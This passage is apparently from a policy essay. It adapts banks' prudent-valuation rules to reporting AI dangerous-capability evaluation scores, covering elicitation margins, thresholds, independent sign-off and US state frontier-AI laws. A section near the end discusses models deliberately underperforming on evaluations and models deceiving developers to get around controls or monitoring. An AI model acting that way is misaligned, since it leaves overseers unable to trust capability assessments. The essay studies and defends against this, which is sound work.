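L is the 90% limit and H is the headline score. A developer with a headline score of 38% has to add 25 points, and one that already reports its best setup's 58% adds 5, so both end up at 63%. Banks that make careful adjustments in their accounts can end up with a larger total deduction, because the formula halves only the gap that remains after those adjustments. Adding the full gap avoids this problem.

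But a developer could still gain by testing less. If it stopped after eleven setups, its best score would be 47%, and adding 5 points would give 52%, which is below the threshold. The developer shouldn't be allowed to use the 5-point margin, because that figure came from thoroughly tested models. The institute could work out a separate margin for incomplete testing by checking how much the older models' scores rose after a similarly early stage. Developers will have a reason to continue only if stopping early usually produces a higher adjusted score than finishing the tests.

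A bank also gets credit only for adjustments that address the same source of uncertainty. OpenAI's adjustment for refusals in biology, for example, doesn't cover a weak scaffold. The threshold could cause double counting too. If danger begins at 65% and experts set the threshold at 60% to allow for weak elicitation, adding 5 points to the score for weak elicitation counts it twice.

The safety margin that the EU's Code of Practice requires probably belongs in the score rather than in the threshold. The threshold can then stay fixed while the margin shrinks for developers that test their models well.

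### When testers have to use judgement

A tester may know that a setup is plausible but lack the time to build it. The bank's expert-based approach suits this situation, and its five factors have rough counterparts in AI evaluation.

| What a bank must consider | What a tester could consider |
|---|---|
| Complexity of the product | How many steps the tasks need |
| Variety of possible models | How far the tested setups' scores differ |
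| A one-way market | How many people are trying to improve scaffolds for such tasks |
| Risks the bank can't hedge | Whether the developer can withdraw the model |
| How well the model captures the payout | How well the tasks stand in for the real harm |

These factors don't produce a number by themselves, so the annual comparison matters more than the list. Finance Sweden, a banking association, questioned this part of the rule in its response to the EBA's proposals, asking how anyone could show that an expert-based method is accurate and reliable.

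AI testers can check expert estimates better than banks can, because they can often run the experiment. Suppose experts predict the gains from eight untested setups, and a separate team then builds and tests them. If the experts predicted an average gain of 4 points and the team measured 6, the developer could multiply the experts' other estimates by 1.5. The experts should make their predictions before anyone sees the results.

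The developer should repeat this comparison for each major model, because once a year is too seldom. OpenAI, for example, published its system card for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The comparison would still have the bank's problem that the sample includes only setups someone managed to build. Experts who are good at predicting the effect of a new prompt may be poor at predicting the effect of a month of fine-tuning.

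### When testers lack access

AI testing would most likely need a fall-back charge when attackers could fine-tune the model but the testers can't. This happens when an outside evaluator tests a model through an ordinary interface shortly before the developer publishes its weights. If the model will stay hosted and nobody outside can fine-tune it, the tester doesn't need a fall-back for fine-tuning.

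A literal copy of the bank's charge would treat the model as having solved every task. Even a model with a best score of 20% would then exceed the threshold, so regulators would probably refuse to apply the rule, just as bank supervisors hesitated to impose the fall-back charge. A graduated scale would be easier to use. The figures below are invented.

| What the testers could use | Points added to the best tested score |
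|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and a version that doesn't refuse | 5 (the normal margin) |
| A version that doesn't refuse, without fine-tuning | 15 |
| Only the released model | 25 |

A model with a best score of 20% stays below the 60% threshold in every row, so poor access doesn't affect the decision. A model with a best score of 50% stays below it only if the testers can fine-tune the model. The scale therefore presses the developer to give more access only when that could change the result. The adjustment should also fall on the developer, because the developer decides what access to give.

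The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has a similar exception. It often calls for state-of-the-art methods, but allows less advanced ones if they can conclusively rule out the risk.

The difficulty is choosing the numbers for the scale. Wallace and colleagues found that fine-tuning gpt-oss hardly changed its cyber results, but a fine-tuned version did far better in biology. The scale would therefore need different numbers for each field, and one model is not enough evidence to set them.

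### Sign-off and records

A bank needs an independent control unit to authorise its AVAs, and a developer can copy this almost directly. The unit should not include anyone who trained the model or whose pay depends on its release. It should approve the assumed attacker, the threshold and the list of setups before testing, and the adjusted score afterwards. It should also be able to order a test of another setup, because it can't learn from a finished list what the best missing scaffold would have scored.

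Staffing may be the hard part, since the people best at elicitation often helped build the model. The European Commission requires banks to have enough resources for robust valuations "even during a stressed period". For an AI developer, that period is the last few weeks before a launch, so the developer should set the testing time before choosing a release date.

The rule's documentation requirement would also apply to an AI report, but the bank's reporting template is a poor example to follow because it has no space for the alternative valuations. An AI report should list every setup the team ran, including the ones that failed, with the score and cost of each.

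Moghadasi and Ghaderi supply much of the remaining list. They ask for the scaffold's exact version, the system prompt, the tools, the stopping rule and a fixed identifier for the test environment. They also ask for the date of the run, because providers sometimes change the model offered under a given name without announcing it. None of the eight agent papers they scored included a fixed identifier for its environment.

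Their most useful request for this purpose is a count of failures by cause. Suppose the model failed 42 of 100 tasks in the best setup, 37 because it had no workable plan and 5 because of faulty tools. Repairing the tools would then add at most 5 points. If faulty tools had caused 25 of the failures, a margin of 5 points would look much too small.

### Why halving the gap fails

A bank deducts only half of each gap because errors on different contracts partly cancel, and only the total loss matters to its capital.

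Dangerous capabilities don't have a total of this kind. If a model can help make a biological weapon, that harm is no smaller because the model is worse at hacking than its developer feared. Adding a score of 58% on hacking tasks to one of 30% on virology questions also produces a meaningless number. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU code compares risks with tiers set in advance, and a developer may release a model only if every systemic risk is acceptable, so a good result on one risk can't offset a bad result on another.

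The margin may even need to grow when a report covers several capabilities. Suppose a developer says that a model is below four thresholds, with a 90% confidence limit for each. If the errors are independent, the probability that all four limits hold is 0.9⁴, or 66%. For 90% confidence in the whole statement, each limit needs a confidence level of 0.9^(1/4), or 97.4%. If the errors are normally distributed around the forecasts, that requires margins about 1.5 times as large.

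| Relationship between four equal errors | Correct multiple of each gap, bank | Correct multiple of each margin, AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Perfectly correlated | 1 | 1 |

The errors in AI testing are probably correlated, because a weak scaffold or a small computing budget lowers many scores together. This correlation brings the multiple closer to 1 but never below it. It also means that when one limit fails, the others are more likely to fail. A developer that uses a separate safeguard for each capability might reasonably keep the ordinary 90% limits, but it shouldn't say it is 90% confident that the model is below all the thresholds.

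Halving would also distort the result for a single capability, because the result would depend on which score was the headline, even for the same model and the same twelve tests. With a headline score of 38%, adding half of the 25-point gap gives 50.5%, which is below both the threshold and the 58% that the model has already achieved. With a headline score of 58%, adding half of the 5-point gap gives 60.5%, which is above the threshold.

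A discount does make sense when several separate uncertainties affect one score. Suppose a tester has 90% margins of 4 points each for scaffolds, fine-tuning and computing budgets. Adding them gives 12 points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, they partly cancel, and the combined 90% margin is √3 × 4, or about 7 points. The discount applies only to the uncertainty, so if the tester expects better scaffolds to add 3 points on average, the tester has to add those 3 points in full.

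The pandemic relief for banks, which reduced the deduction to 34% of each gap, is a further warning. A similar cut in the margin would lower the reported score to 58 + 0.34 × 5, or 59.7%, which is below the threshold. AI developers may face similar pressure when a competitor releases a stronger model or new scaffolds appear quickly. A regulator that wants to give them relief could allow more time to install safeguards without changing the score.

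### A threshold in place of capital

All of a bank's valuation errors can be measured in capital. After the discount, a €1 million gap costs €500,000 of core capital whether it comes from a swap or a barrier option, so the bank has some reason to care about every gap.

Unlike a bank's valuation adjustment, which reduces its capital, an adjustment to an evaluation score has consequences only if it moves the score across a threshold. If the threshold is 60%, raising a score from 20% to 25% changes nothing, but raising it from 58% to 63% may force the developer to delay a release. A developer just above the threshold therefore has a strong reason to look for ways to lower its score by a few points, while a developer far below it has little reason to measure carefully.

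Tiers would soften this. At 50%, for example, the developer might have to monitor use more closely and retest after three months, and at 60% it might have to apply full safeguards. The developer that stopped after eleven setups and reported 52% would then still have to monitor more closely and retest.

The developer should also fix the threshold before testing and apply any change only to later models. Otherwise, it could raise the threshold from 60% to 65% after seeing an adjusted score of 63%. It should also explain what kind of harm the threshold represents, because completing 60% of a set of practice tasks has no natural connection to a successful attack.

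### A draft report

For the hosted model and the criminal group of five described earlier, a short report might contain the following.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Capability | Breaking into a company's network and completing the attack without human help |
| Threshold | 60% of 100 tasks, fixed before testing, with no allowance for weak elicitation |
| Assumed attacker | Five criminals with up to $1 million and one week |
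| Period | Six months |
| Setups tested | Twelve, scoring 22–58%; versions, budgets and costs in the annex |
| Best tested score | 58%, confirmed on fresh tasks |
| Failures in the best setup | 37 without a workable plan, 5 from faulty tools |
| Margin | 5 points, from later gains on 19 older models |
| Adjusted score | 63% |
| Plausible setups not tested | Scaffolds that others may publish during the period; covered by the margin |
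| Signs of deliberate underperformance | None found; checks described in the annex |
| Decision | Apply the safeguards for models that reach the threshold |
| Sign-off | Head of the independent evaluation unit |

A two-sentence summary could read, "The model solved 58% of the tasks in its best test. The developer is 90% confident that the attacker described will not exceed 63% in the next six months, and because 63% is above the 60% threshold, it will apply the stronger safeguards."

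The margin changes the result here. A headline score of 38% would have put the model well below the threshold, and so would the 90th percentile of the twelve scores, 47%. Even the highest tested score is 2 points below the threshold.

### False alarms and hidden differences

The developer in this example will probably install safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary. If later scaffolds added 2 points or more for only 4 of the 19 older models, the chance that this one will reach 60% is about one in five. False alarms delay useful products, block legitimate security researchers and may lead people to ignore threshold announcements.

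Whether the caution is worthwhile depends on the cost of a miss. If p is the chance that the model will reach the threshold, M the cost of missing this and F the cost of a false alarm, the developer should act when:

p × M > (1 − p) × F

With a 90% limit, the developer acts when p exceeds 10%, which is right if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio might be reasonable for some cyberattacks, but it seems much too low for help with a biological weapon. At a ratio of 99 to 1, the developer would need a 99% limit, and the ranking method would require at least 99 older models. Lowering the threshold is probably more practical for the worst harms.

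The EBA settled on a 90% confidence level for banks, but there is no reason to think the same level suits every dangerous capability. Stacking several cautious assumptions would also push the true confidence level above the stated one. Banks complained about this in 2024, when some expected the EBA's proposals to push prudent values far beyond 90% confidence.

Large adjustments can also hide differences between models. Suppose one model has a best score of 58% and another 35%, and testers had only the released version of each. Adding 25 points gives 83% and 60%, so both reach the threshold although the first is clearly stronger. Publishing the unadjusted scores as well solves this, just as a bank keeps the fair value in its accounts and uses the prudent value only for capital. Anyone comparing two models should use scores from the same setups.

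### Models that underperform on purpose

None of this works if a model deliberately does badly in every setup. The scores would be low and close together, so the report would look unusually reliable. The margin wouldn't help, because it is only valid if the new model tried as hard as the older ones. Banks have no equivalent problem, since valuing a barrier option doesn't change its payout.

The evaluator needs separate evidence, such as from comparing the model's performance on ordinary work that requires similar skills or examining its internal workings. If that evidence suggests deliberate underperformance, the developer should withdraw the adjusted score, because adding another 10 points would be a guess. The developer should not rule out the capability until it can explain the results.

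US state laws cover part of this. California, New York and Illinois use almost the same definition of a critical safety incident, which includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must substantially increase catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke it. If a model secretly failed an ordinary hacking test on purpose, that might qualify, depending on whether the test counts as a control or as monitoring.

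### Who could check the report

These state laws are also the most obvious basis for outside checks in the United States. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing a core template. Their main duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires these developers to publish a framework that explains how they define and assess their capability thresholds. For each new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results and outside evaluators' involvement. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a developer couldn't secretly move its threshold from 60% to 65%. But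 the law doesn't require a list of elicitation setups or a margin, so a summary that gave only the 38% might well comply.

The law does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. A developer that measured 58% but presented 38% as the most the model could do would probably violate it, but would have a much stronger defence if it had never run the better setup. The exception is sensible, but here too a developer can benefit from knowing less about its model.

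The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is similar, and its enforcement begins in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The larger sum is only 0.6% of the minimum revenue at which these rules apply to a developer. The Act's new office is more promising because it can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements. It is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, so its staff may have colleagues who already know how banks report uncertain valuations.

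Illinois goes furthest. Its law takes effect in January 2027, and the annual independent audits begin a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the findings. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. It can also see the unredacted versions of published documents, which matters for an elicitation report because the developer may need to keep its best hacking scaffold out of the public version. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

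Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as independent verification, but the audit covers the developer's procedures and not its scores, because the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and doesn't have to rerun any tests. The auditor could confirm that the team tested twelve setups and added 5 points as its framework required, but not that 63% was a good limit. To check that, someone with access to the model, such as AISI or a specialist evaluator, would have to try to score above 63%.

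The audit could still give the adjusted score legal force without a new law. Illinois requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so a developer that wrote the method into its framework would have to apply it, and the auditor would report any material departure. However, a developer that promises only "appropriate elicitation" in its framework can hardly fail the audit, which gives it an advantage over one that promises twelve setups and a calculated margin. New York's office could reduce this advantage by requiring every large developer to report the setups it tested, the best score and the margin it added.
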